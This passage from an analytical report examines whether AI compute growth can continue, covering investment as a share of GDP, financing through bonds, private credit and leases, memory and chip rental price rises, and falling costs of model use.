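The campaigns and lawsuits are well documented, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed the growth of compute. Local opposition might affect the amount of capacity more than its growth rate. Suppose the capacity due each year grows 2.5-fold, and opponents delay a quarter of it by one year. Companies then add 75% of the capacity planned for that year, plus the quarter delayed from the year before, which equals another 10% of that year's plan. New capacity is 15% lower than planned, but after the first two years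 it grows 2.5-fold a year again. To keep growth down, opponents would have to delay or block a larger share every year.

Some forecasts are meant to provoke a reaction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. Warnings about dangerous AI may work the same way. If they led to rules that slowed AI down, the warnings would look mistaken, even if they had been right about what would have happened without the rules.

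### Evidence that companies stop publishing

Forecasts can also change the data available to later forecasters. Once companies believe a research result could help a rival catch up, they have a reason to keep it secret.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that the companies had withheld nothing from the public that was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. But in METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers. The two reports cover different subjects, so they don't establish a trend in secrecy, but Anthropic's reason would apply more strongly as AI research becomes more valuable.

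Outsiders can still learn something from METR's conclusions. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic gave METR private results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. But other forecasters can't refit a curve to data they haven't seen, or tell whether the published points are typical. The gap in Moore's chart shows how much smoother a trend can look when someone selects the points for a particular purpose.

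Secrecy also makes people's reactions harder to forecast. Lucas argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond only if they share those people's view of what is coming. A developer that sees its own research speeding up may order chips for reasons outsiders cannot model. Financial data have become more public, since Anthropic had to publish its revenue, costs and commitments to sell shares. Revenue trends may therefore become easier to check while research trends become harder to check.

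### Whether past trends already include the reactions

Defenders of extrapolation can answer that investors have been reacting to AI forecasts for years, so their reactions are already part of the measured growth. In the equation, the 40% trend includes the effect of b, and a forecaster can extend it without knowing b.

This is correct as long as a and b stay the same, and sometimes they do for a long time. By Mollick's count, Moore's law kept roughly the same pace for almost two decades after the late 1970s. Saravelos warned publicly in 2025 that AI spending couldn't keep accelerating, but it still grew quickly for another year.

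But past data can't include a reaction that hadn't started yet. In 2020, few voters cared about data centres, and no AI developer had contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the political effect was close to zero during the period measured, even a trend that fit the data perfectly would leave it out. Similarly, nothing in the chip industry's earlier three-year cycle suggested that companies would coordinate to shorten it to two years. The defence is therefore strong for the next year or two, because much of the new capacity is already on order, but much weaker for 2030.

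A weakness of the reflexive view is that it can explain almost any result. Its proponents can say that belief sustained growth if it continues, or that a reaction stopped it if it ends. To make the view testable, they have to state the sign and rough size of b in advance.

A correction to a well-known measurement could help estimate b. If METR found an error in its human completion times and revised its chart of time horizons, beliefs about AI would change while the models stayed the same. A change in share prices or chip orders soon afterwards would be evidence of the effect of belief alone. The test would probably reveal more about outside investors than about developers, who have better information about their own models than METR's chart provides.

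## How much of its income an economy can put into AI

The argument that growth must slow depends on a ceiling for AI's share of the economy, and the worked example assumed a ceiling of 10% of world output. Past investment booms give some idea of how much an economy can devote to one technology. AI companies may reach a lower limit first, because the largest are starting to spend more than they take in and need outside funding to cover the difference.

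### What AI investment amounts to now

In 2026, AI capital spending is about 2% of US GDP, or 1% of world output, but published figures vary a lot. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) counts all investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, counts only investment inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, estimates that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026.

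| What is counted | Period | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US data centres and their equipment | Mid-2025 | 0.5% of US GDP |
| The same, plus factories for chips and electronics | Mid-2025 | 1% of US GDP |
| All US investment in IT equipment and software | Mid-2025 | 5% of US GDP |
| Worldwide capex of the five companies | 2025 | 1.2% of US GDP |
| Worldwide capex of the five companies | 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% of US GDP |
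| Worldwide spending on AI data centres | 2026 (forecast) | 0.9% of world output |

Dividing the five companies' worldwide capex by US GDP exaggerates how much the US economy is investing in AI, because some of it is spent abroad and some goes to Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The companies were already investing $155 billion in 2022, and subtracting that amount as ordinary spending lowers the 2026 figure from 2.4% to 1.9% of GDP. Epoch AI makes a similar correction in its estimate of US data-centre investment by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributing only the spending above that trend to AI. But the five-company total also leaves out xAI and the specialist companies that rent out data centres, which together invested another $38 billion in 2025.

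Estimates of how much AI adds to economic growth depend on how imports are treated and which periods are compared. A chip from Taiwan counts as US investment, but statisticians then subtract it as an import, so buying it adds nothing directly to US GDP. Its full price still counts toward what the economy can afford, because someone has to pay it. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI accounted for about a fifth of GDP growth over the previous year, while a March 2026 draft by the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh attributed essentially all the growth in that quarter to AI.

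### The Brookings projection

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper presented at the Brookings Institution in September, gives the most detailed estimate of what the American buildout will cost. It starts from the cost of one 200-megawatt campus for training AI. The building costs about $2.2 billion, its power connections $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar figure of $38 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

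Van Nieuwerburgh then estimates how much capacity companies will actually build. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), his model has 183 gigawatts opening between 2025 and 2032, another 117 gigawatts opening later, and 227 gigawatts, 43% of the total, never being finished. For comparison, his March draft put existing US capacity at about 50 gigawatts.

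The 183 gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. Early spending on projects that open after 2032 brings the total to $10.3 trillion over eight years, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this with earlier American booms. The figures for highways and electrification come from his March draft.

| Investment boom | Years | Average investment, share of US GDP |
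|---|---|---|
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |
| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |

The paper finds that the AI buildout would also be larger than the canal boom. These comparisons are rough. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that he had calculated the historical figures in different ways, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. Between March and September, his estimate for telecoms rose from 0.8% to 1.1%, and his projection for AI rose from 2.8% to 3.63%. The AI figure is also mostly a forecast, while the others measure money already spent. On actual spending, AI in 2026 is roughly level with an average year of the railroad boom.

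Even the record-breaking Brookings projection implies that capex growth will soon slow sharply. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five companies' capex at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026. If those are the first two years of the buildout, $9.1 trillion of the projected $10.3 trillion is left for the next six. Spending would then need to grow only about 19% a year, reaching a little over 5% of GDP in 2032. If it kept growing 70% a year, it would use up the full amount by early 2030. This comparison is approximate because the five companies also build abroad and other companies build in the United States.

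### How high earlier booms went, and how they ended

Aldasoro and colleagues note that AI investment of about 1% of US GDP was similar in size to the shale oil boom of the 2010s. Other countries have put a larger share of their income into one kind of investment. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP. British railway investment peaked in 1847 at around 7% of national income.

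These cases make a ceiling of 5–7% of output plausible for a few years. If capex grew 70% a year from 1% of world output, it would reach 7% in about four years. But the ceiling for the world may be lower, because the world as a whole can't import equipment or borrow abroad during a boom, as a single country can.

The British boom also shows how long investment can continue after investors lose confidence. Railway shares peaked in 1845, two years before construction spending did. Shareholders had paid only a deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked, so the companies kept building with money that investors had promised before share prices fell. By 1850 investment had fallen by more than half. Britain kept the railways, but the growth rate of investment in the 1840s did not predict investment in the 1850s.

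American telecom companies cut their investment roughly in half between 2000 and 2003. They owed about $1 trillion by the time of the crash, and 23 of them went bankrupt. Aldasoro and colleagues find that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point, on average, in the year after the investment booms they studied. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. They also find little sign that investment booms raise growth over the following five years, even when new technology drives them.

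### From cash flow to borrowed money

The five large cloud companies used to pay for nearly everything out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to their accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure (capex) grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so Epoch expected capex to overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's capex had already overtaken its cash flow and Amazon's was doing so, while Microsoft's was not expected to until about the third quarter of 2028. The overall date moves by about a quarter depending on the years included and on seasonal adjustment.

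If both trends continued after the crossing, the companies would soon depend heavily on outside money or savings.

| Years after the crossing | Capex per dollar of operating cash flow | Share of capex not covered by cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.38 | 28% |
| 2 | $1.91 | 48% |
| 3 | $2.64 | 62% |

Without loans or savings, companies investing in AI could increase their capex only as fast as their cash flow grows, which is 23% a year. That is a third of capex's current growth rate, though still much faster than the economy grows. More income from AI could make cash flow grow faster, a possibility that Epoch's simple extension of past trends leaves out.

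The pressure is clearest at Amazon. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion over the year to March 2026, but the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

Companies have turned first to the ordinary stock and bond markets. By June the five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Someone who buys an ordinary Alphabet bond doesn't need to believe AI will be profitable, because Alphabet can repay the debt from its advertising revenue even if the data centres earn nothing.

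Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, is more closely tied to particular projects. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI-related companies have over $200 billion in outstanding private credit, almost 8% of all such lending, and think this could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a larger estimate from Morgan Stanley, in which private credit supplies about $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion that the big cloud companies need for computing between 2025 and 2028. In that estimate, outside investors of all kinds supply more than half of the total.

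Leasing can keep the debt for a data centre off the balance sheet of the company that uses it. Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's cost, at 6.58% interest. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on a series of four-year leases and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves and the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. This arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet, but Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed at least one percentage point more cheaply in its own name, saving over $5 billion. The rating agency Moody's found that the big cloud companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

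As companies move from funding AI with cash flow to issuing bonds, and then to project loans and leases, repayment depends more on AI itself. A company spending its own cash has to persuade only its managers and shareholders, but a lender to a data centre has to believe that the tenant or someone else will still want it years from now. When many projects depend on a few tenants, one disappointing year could make lenders doubt all the projects at once. Lenders can also cut back for reasons unrelated to the technology. In the 1870s, a financial crisis in Europe led investors to try to sell American railroad bonds faster than buyers would take them.

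These arrangements could also help losses spread through the financial system, as Aldasoro and colleagues warned in January 2026. Private credit is less transparent than other lending, and AI companies often finance one another. Some of the new structures may hide debt by moving it off the balance sheet.

Judging by the rates they charge, private lenders don't yet seem very worried about AI companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI-related companies paid 6.2 percentage points above benchmark rates on private credit, compared with 6.1 for others. They think this conflicts with AI companies' high share prices, and conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much. But lenders and shareholders could both be right. A lender receives the same interest however successful AI becomes, so a company can have average default risk and still be worth a great deal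 to its owners.

### When fundraising would exceed the world's wealth

Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, collected the funding rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and projected their growth rates forward. At those rates, the labs' fundraising would quickly outgrow every source of capital.

| | Growth per year | Raised by September 2025 | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
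| OpenAI | 2.2× | $62 billion | $280 billion | $3 trillion | $34 trillion |
| Anthropic | 3.5× | $30 billion | $270 billion | $12 trillion | $520 trillion |
| xAI | 3.3× | $22 billion | $230 billion | $8 trillion | $310 trillion |

If the trends continued, the three labs would have raised an amount equal to over 60% of US venture capital by 2027, and more than all the money in the world's sovereign wealth funds ($14.3 trillion) by 2030. By 2033 they would have raised $864 trillion, compared with total world wealth of about $500 trillion. Heninger calls this reckless extrapolation and doesn't expect it to happen. He concludes that AI would have to create most of the wealth needed to keep the trends going.

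The date depends heavily on the growth rate. If Anthropic's fundraising grew at OpenAI's rate of 2.2-fold a year, its total in 2033 would be about $14 trillion instead of $520 trillion. But so far Anthropic's fundraising has at least matched Heninger's trend. The company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to sell shares in October 2026, when the trend implied a little under $130 billion.

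That filing also undermines Heninger's assumption that labs spend most of their capital on AI instead of saving it, which was his reason for using the money raised as a measure of the money needed. Anthropic still held most of what it had raised. If its fundraising trend broke, it could therefore go some time without cutting spending, and its need for new capital could fall if revenue kept growing.

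### Why financing may not be the first constraint

Lenders have already agreed to fund a lab far beyond its current income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, announced in November 2025 when the company's revenue run rate was under $9 billion. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion in debt, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

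About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can claim the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from their sale, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Google promises to cover part of the loss if the tenant fails to pay.

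Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. The 2.75-percentage-point gap overstates the value of the support, because the supported lenders are also repaid first. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

This is good evidence for the next year or two, but 87% of the chip loan depended partly on Broadcom's credit. Broadcom's exposure on this first deal could reach $29 billion, and it and the lenders hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. On the same terms, the guarantees could approach $600 billion, and a guarantee that large from one company would be worth much less to lenders than the first. Borrowers without such a backer already say financing is harder to get. The Information's write-up of a panel called capital, not compute, the emerging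 bottleneck. The panellists came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power and are much smaller than Google or Amazon.

### What the investment implies about productivity

The size of the investment could be evidence that AI will earn enough to pay for it. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest sensibly, then calculate how productive AI must be to justify the spending.

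In their model, a company keeps adding equipment until another dollar's worth would earn just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. The amount of equipment at that point is proportional to productivity, so a company that wants 2.7 times as much equipment must think it has become 2.7 times as productive. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they were expected to invest $2,452 billion, enough to replace a year's wear on the old equipment, expand to the new level, and replace three years' wear at that level. If m is the jump in productivity,

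2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

which gives m = 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter say that this measures what managers believe, and that managers may be wrong. The investment could be a bubble. Companies may also invest too much because each hopes to win a market that they can't all win. Even if each company expected to be the only survivor, the calculation would still give productivity gains of between 2.0-fold for Amazon and 6.1-fold for Oracle. Using this result to defend the trend has a further weakness. Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was forecast spending for 2026 and 2027, so the calculation assumes that investors will keep paying and can't show that they will.

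The model also shows why a real gain in productivity would not keep investment growing. Once companies have the equipment they want, they only need to replace what wears out. Wachter and Wachter give probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to AI having zero, one or two further jumps of the same size by 2030. They chose these probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty.

| Further productivity jumps by 2030 | GDP added by AI | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
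|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The five companies will invest an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. In the model, investment would later fall by 60% without another jump in productivity, even though the gain behind the original spending was real. With one more jump, investment would end up only slightly above its 2027 level. It could keep growing exponentially only if the jumps continued.

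### Interest rates and crowding out

If AI companies borrow enough, they could push up interest rates and leave less money for everyone else, which economists call crowding out. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) describes how data-centre builders compete for funds with home buyers and a US government that borrows about $2 trillion a year. Borrowing costs were rising sharply when Brown wrote it in September. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that higher rates would not deter much of the construction because the companies were "so gung-ho to build these things".

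We can't conclude from high interest rates alone that capital is running short. Nobody has yet separated AI's effect on rates from the effects of government borrowing and inflation. Rates could also rise because people expect AI to make them richer and therefore save less. In Wachter and Wachter's model, this effect raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point at most for a moderately cautious investor, and by 0.2 points if AI has no further productivity jumps.

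AI builders might care less about interest rates than other borrowers do, because chips lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of their cost. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, a dollar of AI equipment has to earn 40 cents a year, 25 to cover its loss of value and 15 as a return. A dollar of other capital, such as houses and ordinary factories, has to earn 12 cents. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the yearly cost of AI equipment goes up by 2.5% and the cost of other capital by 8%. Higher rates would therefore tend to stop other projects before AI projects.

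Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that US corporate equipment investment would have fallen without AI. This is only weak evidence that AI is crowding out other investment, because tariffs or weak demand could also have reduced that investment.

There is a limited amount of other investment for AI to displace. All private investment in buildings, equipment and software is about 17% of US GDP, and the five companies' capex already equals 14% of that investment. If total investment stayed the same, AI investment of 5% of GDP would take up 29% of it, and 10% of GDP would take up 57%. To avoid displacing other investment on that scale, Americans would have to consume less or borrow more from abroad.

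## Whether computing keeps getting cheaper when AI is the main buyer

The earlier worked example assumed that a dollar buys 30–45% more compute each year, which is the range for chips sold up to the end of 2025. Since then, AI demand has pushed up the price of several things computing needs, most clearly memory, which now costs about four times what it did a year ago.

### How a large buyer moves prices

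A supply curve shows how much producers will sell at each price. For a small buyer it is practically flat, because one extra order hardly changes the total. Suppose prices rise in proportion to total purchases, and everyone else keeps buying the same amount. If a buyer with 1% of the market doubles its order, the price rises 1% and its bill rises to 2.02 times what it was. If the buyer has 40% of the market, the price rises 40%, its bill rises to 2.8 times what it was, and everyone else pays 40% more for the same amount.

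Prices can rise even while production gets cheaper. In many industries, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles, because producers learn from experience. This is the learning curve:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b).

With b = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. But the learning curve describes what producers spend, and buyers also pay for scarcity. A simple way to combine the two is

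price = production cost × (output / planned output)^(1/e)

where e is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output grows when the price rises 1%. The table assumes that cumulative output has doubled, which cuts costs by 20%, and that buyers want 10% more than producers planned to make.

| Elasticity of supply | Price compared with before |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (a flat supply curve) | 20% lower |
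| 0.5 | 3% lower |
| 0.2 | 29% higher |
| 0.1 | 107% higher |

At an elasticity of 0.5, scarcity raises the price by nearly as much as learning lowers it. At lower elasticities, the price rises, and someone who watched only the price would conclude that learning had stopped.

Producers can increase supply more over several years, because they have time to build factories. They also learn to cut costs faster as they produce more, so a large AI industry could make computing more expensive at first and cheaper later.

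### The memory shortage

DRAM chips hold the data a computer's processor is working on. The market research firm Counterpoint estimates that global DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while the number of bits shipped rose only about 4% (Le Monde Informatique, *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %*, 2026).

The average price probably rose roughly fourfold over the year. Shipment growth for the full year is needed to calculate the rise, because the 369% growth in revenue is over a year and the 4% growth in shipments is over a single quarter. Dividing those two figures gives a 4.5-fold rise, but if shipments grew 20% over the year, the average price rose 3.9-fold. Some products rose more. The contract price of one standard 16-gigabit chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's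 *Memory price skyrockets*.

The NAND figures cover the same period, so they give a cleaner result. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that revenue rose about 400% over the year and shipments rose 14%. The average price per bit therefore rose about 4.4-fold (5 / 1.14). If the supply curve didn't shift, the supply elasticity was about 0.09 (ln 1.14 / ln 4.4), lower than anything in the table above. This estimate is rough because sales shifted towards expensive drives for data centres, which would have raised the average price even if no single product's price had changed. On the other hand, better technology would have raised output somewhat even at the old price.

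AI's effect on other buyers closely fits the theory. In November 2025, TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* reported that cloud companies were fairly flexible on price, which led other buyers to raise their offers to secure supply. Producers couldn't respond quickly because, as GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* notes, the industry had too few $20 billion chip factories. Specialists at Counterpoint Research underestimated the shortage. The firm's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* forecast that memory prices would rise by "20% or more" in the first quarter of 2026, but its later estimate for that quarter was 80–90%.

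Memory had been getting cheaper for decades. Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels* reports an August 2026 comparison by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who could not recall a similar reversal in any technology. The site checked other data and found a slightly smaller reversal, with memory last costing this much in 2008, or in 2011 after adjusting for inflation. By either measure, about one year of price increases undid at least 15 years of decline, in a trend that had lasted longer than nearly every AI trend.

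### What dearer memory does to AI hardware

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a kind of DRAM stacked next to the processor. So far the price rise has not much affected HBM. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because older versions got cheaper and the new version, HBM4, was late. HBM had usually cost far more than ordinary DRAM, but by then the two cost nearly the same, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*.

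This protection seems to be ending. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that fourth-quarter prices will rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM. The overall increase can be higher only if HBM prices rise faster than ordinary DRAM prices. Counterpoint's research director thinks HBM4 is heading towards $4 per gigabit, about twice the current average for all DRAM.

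AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory, particularly for agents, which use conventional processors heavily. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems have 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for each conventional processor, nearly three times as much as the previous generation. That memory costs about $23,000 at the third-quarter average of $1.90 per gigabit, compared with $3,000 at 25 cents per gigabit, which is within the previous price range.

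How much this adds to the whole system depends on memory's share of the cost. If memory was 10% of the cost and its price quadrupled, the total would rise 30% and memory's share would reach 31%. If memory was 20%, the total would rise 60% and the share would reach 50%. The second case would cancel more than a year of progress in performance per dollar. (Both starting shares are illustrative, and a server whose memory is mostly HBM has seen a much smaller increase.)

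Other industries have borne much of the cost so far. Phone and PC shipments fell about 20%, and Samsung's phone and network division made a loss in the same quarter that the whole company made a record profit. PC brands are fitting smaller drives to save money. AI companies have been getting more memory partly by outbidding these customers. They can do so only while these customers still have memory to give up. TrendForce expects data centres' demand for flash drives, measured in bits, to grow more than 80% in 2026. If that demand kept growing 80% a year while total flash output grew 14% a year, the drives' share of output would rise 58% a year. Starting from a quarter of the output, they would take all of it in about three years.

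### Making, buying, renting and using

People who disagree about whether AI computing is getting cheaper are often talking about different prices.

| Price | Who pays whom | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Making a chip | A chip designer pays manufacturers and memory makers | Processor, memory and packaging |
| Buying a chip | A cloud company pays the designer | All of that, plus the designer's profit |
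| Renting a chip | An AI developer pays the cloud company | A share of the chip, building, power and cloud company's profit |
| Using a model of fixed ability | A customer pays the AI developer | Rent for however much compute the model needs, plus the developer's profit |

Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar rose 49% a year (90% interval of 36% to 66%), almost entirely because they moved to newer chips. The performance per dollar of an H100 improved only about 8% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, adjusted for inflation. The trend will continue only if designers keep releasing much better chips without raising prices to match.

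For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI uses the cost of making them, since the two companies didn't sell them. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit. A large buyer can avoid paying that profit by designing its own chips, which a small buyer usually can't do, but it can make this saving only once.

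The series ends just before the steepest rise in memory prices, and because it uses fixed prices for most chips, it could miss an increase even if it were extended. It is good evidence that computing got cheaper while AI demand was already growing quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about the shortage. More recent figures show that AI chip production, at least, has not stalled. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter and with twice the total computing power.

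The shortage raised rental prices much sooner. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected it to fall, because newer chips do the same work for less. At the March price, renting an H100 for a year costs about $20,600, compared with $26,000 to buy one in 2025.

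Demand for AI agents and generated video was the main cause of the shortage of chips to rent, but higher memory prices made it worse. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent. Cloud companies also raised their on-demand prices, but customers still kept all the chips they were renting, and some competed to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a newer B200.

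October 2025 was a low point, so the 38% overstates the longer trend. SemiAnalysis also mentions that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years before, even though the hardware should have lost much of its value by then. SemiAnalysis bases its index on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks it against actual deals, though it arranges some of those deals itself.

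Electricity is a small part of the rent on AI hardware. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of hardware uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the computing equipment for a gigawatt costs about $28 billion, and by Wachter and Wachter's figures it has to earn 40 cents a year for each dollar it cost, or about $11 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would add about 5% to the yearly cost. Opening a month late would cost more than a year of that extra expense, so AI companies have good reason to outbid other customers for power. SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products that AI demand has made more expensive.

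### When new factories open

Economists typically expect high prices to end a shortage by attracting new supply. This has happened repeatedly in memory. In the previous boom, server memory peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018, and DRAM later sold for 20–30 cents. The price of solar-grade silicon also collapsed after a shortage. Memory makers can afford to expand. TechInsights expects the three largest to have about $300 billion left over from their DRAM businesses in 2026 after paying for investment, 65% more than in the whole previous decade. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) already raises the risk of building too much.

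New factories may not relieve the memory chip shortage before 2028. Samsung's finance chief expects shortages to deepen in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2028 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch*, 2026). Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028 (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). The chairman of Adata, which sells memory products, thinks the shortage could last another decade despite the expansions (Udinmwen, *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*, 2026). This last forecast deserves the least weight because sellers benefit when customers fear a long shortage. The 2028 date is more credible because it is based on known factory schedules.

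DRAM price increases have already slowed. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026), compared with a forecast rise of 10–15% in the fourth. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports TrendForce's explanation that long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all purchases, and that phone and PC makers can't afford much more. The slowdown therefore doesn't necessarily mean that supply is catching up. TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, but it also expects price increases to speed up again in early 2027.

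Demand for memory might also be much larger than producers planned for by the time their new factories open. Suppose AI's demand for memory doubles every year. If AI uses 5% of all memory, that doubling adds 5% to total demand that year, which producers can easily match. If AI uses half, it adds 50%. Past shortages ended partly because no single use of memory was both that large and growing that fast.

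The memory shortage will probably end, but 2028 falls within it. If performance per dollar did not improve from 2026 through 2028, a dollar at the end of 2028 would buy less than a third of the compute that 49% yearly growth implies. That is a pessimistic case, since new chip designs will keep improving performance per dollar. If memory prices then returned to their old learning curve, most of the gap would close, and a forecast for 2035 might hardly need changing.

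### The price of using a model

Customers care less about the price of chips than about what it costs to get a task done. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this for three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software bugs). For each model they multiplied the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. That gives the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted

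log(cost of running the test) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × time

after rescaling the scores so that gains near 100% count for more. The coefficient b₂ shows how fast the cost changes for a model of unchanged ability. Their main results include only models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
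|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.8× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× | 1.6× |

The software result is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose. The other two results are much more reliable. They are also far below some earlier estimates, which went up to 1,000-fold a year, partly because those estimates used the price per token and didn't account for how many more tokens recent models use.

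Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers can't charge much more than their costs. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of using these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. The difference between 4.6 and 5.3 probably came from competition.

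Using a model of fixed ability should therefore keep getting cheaper even in a shortage. If chips stopped improving in value for money, the 5.3-fold yearly fall in price would become 3.7-fold. If rents also rose 38% in a year, it would still be 2.7-fold. This assumes that AI companies don't raise their profit margins, which they might do if demand outran their capacity. The data also end in November 2025, before most of the rental increase. Gundlach and colleagues left out cases where a model's price went up because they thought cheap providers had stopped offering it. That was reasonable at the time, but leaving out such cases in 2026 could hide the effects of a shortage.

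By contrast, running the record-holding model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. If the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one did.

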